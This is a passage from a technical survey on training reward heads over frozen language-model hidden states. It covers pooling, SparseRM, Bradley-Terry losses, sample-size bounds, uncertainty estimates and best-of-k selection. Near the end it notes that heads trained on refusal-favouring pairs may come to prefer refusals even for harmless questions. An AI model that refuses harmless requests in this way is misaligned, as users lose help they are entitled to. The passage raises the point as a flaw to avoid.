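Developers also have to decide which tokens to leave out. Chat models receive extra tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. In the high-stakes training data, these made up 53% of the tokens and were identical in both classes, so Bajwa and Poesio removed them. The prompt tokens in a preference pair should also be left out. They come before the response, so their hidden states are the same for both responses and cannot help to rank them. Averaging over the prompt and response together also adds a length cue, because the prompt makes up a larger share of the average when the response is short. A head that reads only the last token may learn to recognise the cut-off if some training responses end naturally and others stop at a length limit.

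### Reading every token at every layer

A head can also read all of a model's hidden states instead of a chosen subset. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) do this in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, using a frozen Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as it processes a prompt. They combine the token states within each layer into one vector, then combine the 29 resulting vectors (28 layers plus the input) into a single vector for a linear classifier.

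They tried three ways of combining tokens and layers, and used the same one in both steps. The first takes the mean or maximum. The second is a gate that gives each token or layer $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\tanh(w \cdot h_i)}$. The third and most elaborate is self-attention, which also mixes information between the tokens or layers before pooling. The table reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. ToxicChat contains real user prompts, and WildGuardMix is a larger and more varied safety dataset.

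| Way of combining | Trained numbers | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 | 29.7 ms |
| Gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 | 30.9 ms |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 | 40.3 ms |

The model alone takes 26.4 ms per prompt. The ranking was the same on ToxicChat with two other backbones, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Learned weights therefore help, and they help most under distribution shift. The number of trained parameters is probably not the reason, since self-attention probes with 18 to 283 million of them all scored between 82.8 and 84.5 on ToxicChat.

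The benefit of reading all the layers is less clear. Meyoyan and Del Corro don't test the same token pooling on one well-chosen layer, which is the comparison a developer needs. They point out that for toxic prompts the gate spreads its weight over layers 17 to 28, with no layer dominating, but the formula is partly responsible for this spread. The hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1, so no layer can have more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. With 29 items, one item can get at most 21% of the total weight.

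The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. The smallest training set in these experiments had 7,000 examples, and Meyoyan and Del Corro say they don't know how few would be enough. With a thousand preference pairs, the self-attention probe would have 35,000 trained parameters per pair. The gate is more realistic, as is a variant that trains one classifier per layer and learns how to weight their outputs.

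### SparseRM step by step

Instead of adding tokens and layers, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, keep one hidden state and select which directions in it the head may use. They get the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its first half computes how strongly each direction is active,

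$$f(h) = \max(0,\; W h + c)$$

where $W$ and $c$ are trained and the maximum applies to each number separately. Its second half rebuilds the hidden state as $\hat h = \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j$, where $d_j$ is direction $j$. Training penalises both the error in $\hat h$ and the total activity, so most $f_j$ are zero for any given text. Researchers can often describe in words what makes a direction active. The method then has five steps.

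1. Run each prompt and response through the frozen backbone and take the last token's hidden state at one layer. Liu and colleagues use layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B-it, 31 of Gemma-2-9B-it and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. Pass it through the first half of a ready-made sparse autoencoder for that layer and note which directions are active.
3. For each direction, subtract the share of rejected responses on which it is active from the share of preferred ones. A direction active on 30% of preferred and 12% of rejected responses gets 0.18. Keep the 128 directions with the highest differences and the 128 with the lowest.
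4. Go back to the original hidden state $h$ and compute $h \cdot d_j$ for each of the 256 directions.
5. Feed these 256 numbers into a small network with 512 intermediate units, which outputs the score. By the usual count, this network has about 132,000 trained numbers.

The head trains on a margin loss, $\max(0, \gamma - (r^+ - r^-))$, which is zero once the preferred response's reward exceeds the other's by at least $\gamma$. With the 9B backbone, this loss gave 94.4% accuracy on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 94.0% for the Bradley-Terry loss and 85.7% for a loss that labels each response good or bad separately. On the other two datasets, the margin loss was 1.5 and 2.2 points more accurate than Bradley-Terry.

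Liu and colleagues trained a separate SparseRM head on about 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets: Red-Teaming, which contains attempts to provoke bad responses, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They compared SparseRM with four reward models trained on the same data with LoRA, two that output a score and two that write out a verdict. With the 9B backbone, SparseRM was the most accurate on TruthfulQA and beat most of the other models on the safety sets, with less than 1% as many trained parameters.

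The dictionary makes the head easier to inspect. Among the ten strongest directions for TruthfulQA, the published descriptions include "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". The dictionary also limits the choice of layer to those that already have a trained sparse autoencoder. For Gemma-2-9B-it, these were only layers 9, 20 and 31, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a better layer may lie between them. For Llama, the researchers had to use autoencoders trained on the version without instruction tuning.

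### Whether the chosen directions help

The next table compares four inputs to the head, all from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-it. The numbers are percentages of test pairs ranked correctly.

| What the head reads | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How active the chosen directions are, $f_j(h)$ | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
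| Projections onto the chosen directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The safety test sets have about 1,000 pairs each, so a tenth of a point is about one pair. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the head that reads the whole hidden state ranks three more pairs correctly than the head that reads the chosen directions, which is no evidence of a difference. The chosen-direction head ranks 14 more correctly than the random-direction head. Those two heads ranked the same pairs, so the uncertainty in their gap depends on $n$, the number of pairs that exactly one of them ranked correctly. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about $\sqrt{n}$, and 14 is more than twice that only if $n$ is below 49. The heads made 56 and 70 errors, so for $n$ to be that low, they would need to share at least 39 errors. Liu and colleagues don't report the overlap, but the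 chosen directions also score 2.2 and 2.9 points higher on the other datasets, so they are probably a little better than random ones.

Random directions work surprisingly well, which suggests that the information needed to rank these pairs is easy to recover from many different summaries of the hidden state, and that choosing the summary carefully adds only a point or two. Uehara and colleagues' results also suggest that a sparse autoencoder does little to improve accuracy. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, their classifiers averaged 86.8% over the 14 categories with an autoencoder and 88.4% without. The autoencoder did make the classifiers simpler, with each needing 2 to 5 dividing planes instead of 5 to 25.

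Liu and colleagues' main argument for SparseRM concerns what happens when the heads are used. They prompted the generator to write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, discarded the pairs in which the head scored the incorrect answer higher, and trained the generator on the rest with DPO. The scorer's backbone stays frozen here, but the generator doesn't. These are the results for the 9B model:

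| Filter for the training pairs | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Standard reward model, LoRA | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| Best of the four LoRA models | 79.3 | 61.2 | 64.7 |
| Head on the whole hidden state | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

SparseRM leads the whole-state head by 1.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, or about 12 pairs, and leads no filter by about 18 pairs. By the same reasoning as before, the two generators being compared would have to disagree on fewer than 36 pairs for the first gap to stand out from chance, and on fewer than 81 for the second. These thresholds account only for chance in the choice of test pairs. Repeating the training would add more variation, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars and report the best of five rounds. SparseRM beats the whole-state head on all three datasets, but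 if the two were equally good, this would still happen by chance one time in eight.

Filtering made a larger difference with the 2B model. Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 73.4% without a filter to 79.5% with SparseRM. One of the LoRA models reached 79.4%, so the gain seems to come from a decent filter rather than from sparse directions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SparseRM led the best LoRA model by 0.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and trailed it by 0.3 on TruthfulQA.

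The safety scores are the share of held-out pairs in which the generator gives a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one, so they also don't measure how safely it writes. Some of the examples in the Red-Teaming prompt make a questionable distinction between correct and incorrect answers. For a question about stealing clothes, the "correct" answer is a polite refusal and the "incorrect" one is "You can't steal clothes." A generator trained on such pairs may learn to write longer refusals.

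### Does SparseRM resist distribution shift?

The whole-state head was as accurate as SparseRM on the test pairs but slightly worse as a filter. Liu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because the head was trained on an existing dataset but had to score the generator's answers when used as a filter. They argue that the chosen directions capture stable features of preference, while the whole hidden state contains more information that varies with the source of the answers.

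To support this, Liu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between training responses and generated responses, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity was higher for the 256 projections than for the whole hidden states. But discarding parts of a vector can raise similarity whatever those parts contain. For example, the vectors $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ have a cosine similarity of −0.6. If we keep only the first number of each, the similarity becomes 1, even if the second number separated good answers from bad. They also show two-dimensional plots in which good and bad responses look better separated after projection. Such plots can suggest an explanation, but they don't measure how accurately either head ranks the new answers.

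Their explanation may still be right, since a head with 256 inputs has fewer ways to fit quirks of the 1,000 training pairs. But a head that reads random directions has that advantage too, and Liu and colleagues don't report how random directions did as a filter. A direct test would be to have people label a few hundred of the generated pairs and compare the heads' accuracy on them. Some evidence against their explanation comes from earlier work, cited by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, in which simple probes transferred to new data better than sparse autoencoders did.

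The whole hidden state is currently the better default input. It needs no autoencoder, works at any layer and was just as accurate. SparseRM is worth the extra work when someone needs to see what the head is responding to.

### Reading only a few coordinates

Xu and colleagues looked for sparsity in the hidden state's own coordinates, without a dictionary. They trained a small network on hidden states to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, mostly in mathematics, then removed the coordinates that the network's first layer weighted least. The network's accuracy hardly changed even when fewer than 1% of the coordinates remained, which would be about 40 of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

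These coordinates also seem to matter for the model's own reasoning. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one early layer at a time of a 7B Qwen model that normally solves 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell to an average of 20.3% across four such layers, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed random coordinates. Recall of facts, which they tested in one layer, barely suffered. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected coordinates may overlap with unusually large ones, and damaging those could harm reasoning for other reasons.

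This result is consistent with the success of random directions in SparseRM, because each random direction mixes all the coordinates, including the few that matter. But a developer can't simply start with 40 coordinates. Xu and colleagues found theirs by first training on the full hidden state, so a small preference set would have to support both that training and the selection. Their labels record whether an answer was right, and they did not test whether a hospital's preferences about wording, or a security team's about safe advice, are concentrated in so few coordinates.

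## Training the head and judging how much data it needs

Once developers have saved the hidden states, training a linear head takes very little computation. The hidden states for 1,000 preference pairs come to about 8 million numbers, or 16 megabytes at two bytes each. Estimating the head's weights accurately is harder, because there are 4,096 weights and only 1,000 comparisons.

### The pairwise loss and its gradient

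Let $h^+$ be the hidden state of the preferred response, $h^-$ that of the rejected one, and $d = h^+ - h^-$ their difference. The gap between the two scores is

$$(w \cdot h^+ + b) - (w \cdot h^- + b) = w \cdot d$$

so the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair becomes $-\log \sigma(w \cdot d)$. The gradient is the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z) - 1$, so the chain rule gives

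$$\nabla_w \left[-\log \sigma(w \cdot d)\right] = -\left(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d)\right) d$$

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta\,(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d))\,d$ to the weights. The factor $1 - \sigma(w \cdot d)$ is the probability that the head assigns to the wrong answer, so the update is close to zero for a pair the head already orders correctly by a wide margin and close to $\eta d$ for a pair it gets badly wrong.

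For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers and a pair has $d = (1, -0.5)$. If the weights start at zero, the gap is 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693. One step of size 1 adds $0.5d$ to the weights, giving $w = (0.5, -0.25)$. The gap is now 0.625, the probability is 65% and the loss is 0.429. The next step adds only $0.35d$ and lowers the loss to 0.297.

With many pairs, the optimiser averages these steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, so a developer can use any standard logistic regression program. The developer enters each pair twice, as $d$ with label 1 and as $-d$ with label 0, and turns off the intercept.

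Because the backbone is frozen, this loss is convex, which means that the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ on large weights leaves exactly one best solution. Setting the gradient to zero shows what it looks like:

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\right) d_i$$

The trained head is a weighted sum of the difference vectors, with the most weight on the pairs it still fits worst. Any consistent difference between preferred and rejected responses therefore ends up in $w$, whether or not the developers intended it. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* derives a version of this formula and includes an example. Its heads score image captions using a frozen model that processes images and text. One head, trained on pairs in which a person wrote the preferred caption and a model wrote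 the rejected one, ranked only 36% of benchmark pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The main experiments avoid this problem by pairing a human caption with a version in which one fact is changed, such as the colour of a fence, so that author, length and style stay nearly the same.

The optimiser's settings mattered far less than the choice of training pairs. The same researchers tried 540 combinations of learning rate, score scaling and weight penalty. Every head correctly ordered at least 99.5% of pairs like those used in training, and using other data to choose among the heads changed benchmark accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. In contrast, two heads trained on separate halves of the edited captions had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. The standard training run used 51,200 pairs, counting repeats, for a head with 2,048 weights,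 but the weight penalty has much more influence with 1,000 pairs and 4,096 weights.

### Why the scores have no natural zero

Because $b$ cancels in the gap, its gradient is zero for every pair, and training leaves it at its starting value. A response that scores 0 could therefore be terrible or excellent.

The scale can also shift from one prompt to the next, because any term that depends only on the prompt cancels too. Suppose one number in the hidden state measures caution and is higher for all medical answers than for legal ones. The worst medical answer might then outscore the best legal answer, even if the head correctly orders every pair of answers to the same prompt. This does no harm when a system chooses among responses to one prompt, but no single cut-off score would suit both fields.

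Comparing responses across prompts is one way to put their scores on a common scale. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* takes eight pairs at a time and trains the head to score each preferred caption above all eight rejected ones. This works if every preferred response is better than every rejected one, which is plausible for correct and altered captions. It is much less plausible for expert preferences, where the rejected response in one pair may be better than the preferred response in another. Even when the method works, the zero point of the scale remains arbitrary.

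### Direct Preference Heads

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović proposed two losses for their direct preference heads, and one of them does fix a zero. Their separable loss scores each response on its own, much as a probe does:

$$-\left[(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(r^+) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-r^+)\right] - \left[\varepsilon\log\sigma(r^-) + (1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(-r^-)\right]$$

The number $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 0.5, sets the amount of label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly doubtful. Without smoothing, training would push $r^+$ up and $r^-$ down forever. With it, the derivative for the preferred response is $\sigma(r^+) - (1 - \varepsilon)$, which reaches zero at

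$$r^+ = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović used $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the target is $\log 9$ (about 2.2) for preferred responses and $-\log 9$ for rejected ones.

Their contrastive loss applies the same smoothing to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(r^- - r^+)$$

Now only the gap has a target, again 2.2. Scores of 2.2 and 0 satisfy it, and so do scores of 102.2 and 100.

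The separable loss trains $b$, and a score of 0 then means roughly that a response is as likely to win as to lose in this particular dataset. It doesn't separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, because each target depends on the other response in the pair. If both responses are dangerous, the less dangerous one still has a target of 2.2, and if both are excellent, the slightly worse one has a target of −2.2. A developer who wants 0 to mean "acceptable" still has to check it against yes-or-no labels.

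Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović compared the two losses on a model with 551 million weights, which they trained together with the head. The separable loss did better on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. The contrastive loss did better on tests of choosing the right ending for a text. On one of these, HellaSwag, the simplest head reached 50.9% accuracy with the contrastive loss and 46.6% with the separable loss. They suggest that several endings can be plausible in these tasks, so it is a mistake to train the head to score the losing ones as bad. In pairs of expert-rated responses, the losing response is often plausible too, so the contrastive loss is the better default for a narrow domain.

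They also trained heads on four frozen Qwen 1.5 models. The table shows the results for the two chat models as percentages. "Own probabilities" means choosing the answer that the model itself gives the highest average probability per token. GPT4All is a set of commonsense reasoning tests.

| Model | Method | GLUE | GPT4All | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | Own probabilities | 39.8 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
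| | Reward head | 49.0 | 49.7 | 46.9 |
| 1.8 billion weights | Own probabilities | 53.9 | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| | Reward head | 62.4 | 54.5 | 53.3 |

The heads beat the models' own probabilities on GLUE and lost on RACE, and the two models without chat training showed the same pattern. The heads had been trained on examples from all these tasks, which probably explains some of the gain on GLUE and makes the loss on RACE more striking. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović conclude that the frozen hidden states lack the features needed for long passages. They may be right, but their heads used only the last token's hidden state at the last layer, and an earlier layer might have done better. This is an early result on very small models, but it shows that a model can answer a question using information that a head can't extract from one hidden state.

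### Noisy labels and preferences that don't fit

Label smoothing limits how confident a head becomes but gives little protection against learning wrong labels, although Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović say it makes their heads robust to them. Suppose an annotator has marked the worse response as preferred, and the head currently scores the better one higher by 4. The ordinary Bradley-Terry update multiplies $d$ by 0.98 in the wrong direction, and training with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ only reduces that multiplier to 0.88. A head with more weights than pairs can usually minimise the smoothed loss by scoring the response marked as preferred 2.2 higher in every pair, including the mislabelled ones.

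If several experts have judged each pair, developers can use the real split instead of the same $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Let $s$ be the share of experts who chose the first response, and let $d$ be the first hidden state minus the second. The loss is

$$-s\log\sigma(w \cdot d) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-w \cdot d)$$

and its target gap is $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. A two-to-one vote has a target of 0.69, so the head learns that the responses are close. A unanimous vote has an infinite target and still needs a little smoothing or a weight penalty. In HealthRubrics, where 45% of the pairs split two to one, a majority vote would discard this information. Three votes are a rough estimate of how the whole profession would divide, but they are better than treating every label as equally certain.

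Some preferences cannot fit any set of scores. For example, 70% of experts might prefer A to B, 70% B to C, and 70% C to A, perhaps because each comparison draws attention to a different quality. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed preferences, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs. If each comparison in this example is equally common, the closest model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

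A good fit can be misleading too. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources. The ideal score is then

$$r(x, y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the first and second source produce response $y$ to prompt $x$. If experts wrote all the preferred responses and a chatbot wrote all the rejected ones, the score measures how much more likely an expert was to write the text. The model's assumption would hold perfectly, and the head could still be useless for choosing among several responses from the chatbot.

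### Why a perfect fit to the training pairs proves nothing

A head with 4,096 weights can memorise 1,000 training pairs, even if their labels are random. It fits every pair if $w \cdot d_i = 1$ for each difference vector $d_i$, and these 1,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns always have a solution when the difference vectors are linearly independent. Swapping labels only replaces some $d_i$ with $-d_i$, so a solution still exists. For difference vectors in general position with random labels, the chance of a perfect fit is still 50% at 8,192 pairs, twice the number of weights.

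Once the head orders every training pair correctly, the plain Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher in every pair, the average loss is 0.31. Doubling the weights lowers it to 0.13, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.00005. The tenfold increase leaves the rankings unchanged but raises the predicted probabilities from 73% to 99.995%. A head trained this way will give near-certain predictions on pairs that experts disagree about.

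The penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ prevents this. In the earlier example with the single pair $d = (1, -0.5)$, training without a penalty pushes the predicted probability toward 100%. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it stops at 86%, and with $\lambda = 1$ at 62%. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because weights that start at zero have less time to grow. Developers can choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the pairs, testing on the rest, and repeating until every fifth has been tested on. As with any other split, all the pairs from one prompt belong in the same fifth.

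Using fewer features also reduces overfitting. A developer could keep a few hundred combinations of the 4,096 numbers, such as those along which the hidden states vary most, or use the 256 projections from SparseRM. The head is then very unlikely to fit 1,000 random labels perfectly. This helps only if the remaining features still carry information about the quality the experts were judging.

### How the error shrinks with more pairs

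The best-known mathematical answer to "how many pairs?" comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is a linear function $w^* \cdot h$ of known features, which is the situation of a linear head on a frozen backbone if the assumption is right. With $p$ features and $n$ pairs, let $\hat w$ be the weights that fit the pairs best. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

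$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left((\hat w - w^*) \cdot d_i\right)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{p + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted gap, taken over the training pairs. On the right, $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB}}$$

where $L$ is the greatest length of a hidden state and $B$ is the greatest length allowed for the weight vector. No score can exceed $LB$ in size. If $LB$ is close to 0, $\gamma$ is about 0.25, and if $LB$ is 3, it is 0.045. The bound gets worse as scores get larger because a comparison with a nearly certain outcome gives little information about the exact size of the gap.

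For 4,096 features and 1,000 pairs, the bound is about 8 even with $C = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the best possible $\gamma$. An error of 8 in the gap could turn a toss-up into a 99.97% certainty, so the guarantee is useless here. The bound falls to 2 with 256 features and the same 1,000 pairs, and to 0.8 with 4,096 features and 100,000 pairs. Since $C$ is unknown, we can't use these numbers to predict the error of a real head, but their proportions are useful. The bound shrinks with $\sqrt{p/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many pairs or a quarter as many features. Going from 4,096 features to 256 improves it as much as collecting 16 times as many pairs.

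The left-hand side measures errors only along the differences in the training set, and 1,000 pairs can cover at most 1,000 of the 4,096 directions. If a new pair differs in some other direction, the theorem gives no useful limit on the error. The diversity of the pairs therefore matters as well as their number. Zhu and colleagues also assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the bound does not cover errors from shared bias or circular preferences.

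Pukdee and colleagues identify two other factors that affect how many comparisons are needed. The first is the margin, since larger gaps in quality make preferences easier to learn. The second is connectivity, or how well chains of comparisons link the responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, their labels alone are not enough to rank A against C. A reward head can partly fill such gaps because responses share features, but only if those features mean the same thing in both groups.

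### Which rewards can be learned at all

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) examines whether any method can learn to pick acceptable responses from finite data, given a set of possible reward functions. This question is more basic than how fast the error falls. The generator is frozen and gives an acceptable response to each prompt with at least some fixed probability. The training data consist of prompts with $k$ sampled responses each, and every response is correctly labeled "accept" or "reject". For a new prompt, the system samples $k$ responses and has to pick an acceptable one.

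Hanneke and colleagues prove that the problem is learnable if and only if a number they call the alignment dimension is finite. This is the largest number of response pairs, each pair answering one prompt, that the set of reward functions can fit no matter which response in each pair is labeled the winner. The set fits a labeling if at least one of its functions accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers.

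Picking one good response can be much easier than judging them all. In one of their examples, every prompt has two possible responses. The first is always acceptable, and the second is acceptable only for some prompts, with no pattern. Nobody could learn to label the second response correctly on new prompts. But the alignment dimension is zero, because a system can return the first response whenever it appears among the samples. If the first response doesn't appear in enough samples, the second is almost certainly acceptable. A reward head may similarly be good at choosing responses and poor at deciding whether a single response is safe.

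For a linear head with a cut-off, the alignment dimension is at most the number of features. Accepting one response and rejecting another fixes the sign of $w \cdot d$, and a vector of $p$ weights can produce every combination of signs on at most $p$ differences. Linear heads are therefore learnable in this sense. The theory's estimates of how much data they need are very wide, though. Suppose that half of the generator's responses are acceptable and the developers will tolerate a bad choice on 10% of prompts. Six samples per prompt are then enough, and leaving aside a constant and some logarithms, the upper bound on the number of training prompts is

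$$\frac{k^2}{0.1} \times 4{,}096 = 360 \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.5 \text{ million}$$

The lower bound in the same work shows only that 28 or fewer training prompts are not enough in the worst case. A thousand prompts falls between the two bounds, so the theory does not settle whether that is enough. The theory also assumes error-free labels, and Hanneke and colleagues leave real-valued rewards learned from preference pairs as an open problem.

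For now, developers have to measure how much data they need. They can train heads on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs, repeat each size with several random subsets, and plot accuracy on held-out pairs, much as Li, Jelassi and colleagues did for Q-Probe. If accuracy is still rising clearly between 500 and 1,000 pairs, more labels will probably help. If it has levelled off well below the rate at which experts agree with each other, the problem is more likely to be the criterion or the hidden states. The held-out set has to be large enough to show the difference, because with 200 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

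### Estimating the head's uncertainty

Even a good head will meet responses unlike any in its training data, and these can't be identified from its score alone. A common remedy is to train several heads on the same hidden states and measure how much their scores differ. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a set of small neural networks on a frozen backbone, with the average of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The backbone has to process each response only once, so extra heads add very little computation. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten linear heads on Gemma-2B-it have 20,480 trained weights in total, although the researchers partly trained the backbone with one head before they froze it.

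Linear heads have a convex loss, so with a weight penalty, every head trained to completion on the same pairs arrives at the same weights, and their predictions no longer differ. To avoid this, developers can train each head on a different random resample of the prompts, or penalise each head for moving away from its own random starting point instead of from zero. With the second method, every training step adds a multiple of some $d_i$, so the heads keep their random differences in the directions that the pairs don't cover, where the uncertainty is greatest.

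The undefined zero also makes it harder to measure disagreement between heads. Suppose three heads score response A at 1, 4 and −2, and response B at 0, 3 and −3. The standard deviation for each response is 3, which looks like serious disagreement, yet all three heads score A exactly 1 higher than B. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, adds a term proportional to $(r^+ + r^-)^2$ to the loss to keep each head's scores centred on zero. It is simpler to compute the standard deviation of the gap between the two responses' scores instead of that of each score.

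Another method needs only one head. It starts from a prior belief that the weights follow a normal distribution around zero, then works out how far the preference pairs narrow that distribution. The standard shortcut, called the Laplace approximation, centres a normal distribution on the trained weights and takes its spread from the curvature of the loss:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\left(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\right) d_i d_i^\top$$

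Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the loss is a sum over pairs instead of an average. For a new pair with difference $d$, the standard deviation of the predicted gap is $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$. In the two-number example with $\lambda = 1$, this standard deviation starts at 1.12 for the difference $(1, -0.5)$ and falls to 0.98 after training on that pair. For the perpendicular difference $(0.5, 1)$, it stays at 1.12, because the training pair contains no information about that direction. With 4,096 features, $H$ has 16.8 million entries, which is manageable. For all the weights of a language model, $H$ would be far too large, so researchers usually apply the method only to the last layer.

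*RewardUQ* tests this Bayesian linear head against a set of 20 small networks and two methods that also change the backbone. No method was best in every setting, but the Bayesian linear head had the best combination of accuracy and confidence in most. Both frozen-backbone methods did much better when the backbone was already a reward model, fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was an ordinary Qwen3 model. With the ordinary models, the methods that changed the backbone did better. The training sets had at least 62,000 pairs, so these results don't show how reliable the estimates are with a thousand.

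One of the two main uses of uncertainty estimates is to choose responses cautiously, by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from each score. If response A scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and B scores 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting one standard deviation puts B ahead. Zhu and colleagues show that for any number of comparisons $n$ above one, there is a problem with four possible responses in which picking the highest score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average. A rarely compared response may have a high score by luck, and picking the highest score favours such responses. The cautious rule's loss in the same problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

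The other use is deciding which pairs the experts should label next. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reports that choosing pairs uniformly at random is inefficient when the labelling budget is small. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used the Laplace approximation to choose pairs for a reward model based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Averaged over three runs, their best setting reached 59.7% accuracy after 1,400 pairs, compared with 56.1% for random choice. After 3,500 pairs, the figures from a single run were 63.5% and 54.9%.

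All five settings that Cercola and colleagues tested beat random choice at both sizes, but the labels came from another reward model, not people, and they also trained the last two layers of the backbone. With 3,500 pairs, the best setting put all its weight on comparing strong candidates and none on finding uncertain pairs, so the uncertainty estimates may not account for most of the improvement. A developer who selects pairs this way should still choose the test pairs at random, because a test set of unusually hard comparisons would give a misleading accuracy.

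None of these estimates can detect a mistake that all the training pairs encourage. If every pair resembles the bribery example, in which the better response was a refusal, all the heads in an ensemble will learn to favour refusals. Their scores will agree, so the estimated uncertainty will be low even when the user has asked a harmless question.

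## Using the scores to choose or steer outputs

A reward head's scores have three uses: choosing among complete responses, steering the text during generation, and blocking bad responses. Choosing among complete responses is the easiest to build, and most research focuses on it.

### Best-of-k and softmax selection

Best-of-$k$ selection samples $k$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Q-Probe, the linear head that Li and colleagues published in 2024, comes with a more general rule. The system samples $k$ responses from the frozen generator, scores them, and returns response $i$ with probability

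$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

This function is called softmax, and a smaller $\beta$ makes it favour high scores more strongly. Suppose three responses score 2, 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$ their chances of being chosen are 67%, 24% and 9%. At $\beta = 0.5$ the top response's chance rises to 87%, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the rule becomes best-of-$k$.

Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt has no effect under either rule, but rescaling the scores changes the softmax probabilities. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer who retrains the head with a different weight penalty has to choose $\beta$ again.

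### What softmax selection converges to

It may seem wasteful to return a response that didn't get the highest score. The justification is a theorem about what happens as $k$ grows. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the generator writes response $y$ to a given prompt. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of returning $y$ approaches

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_0}\left[e^{r(y')/\beta}\right]$$

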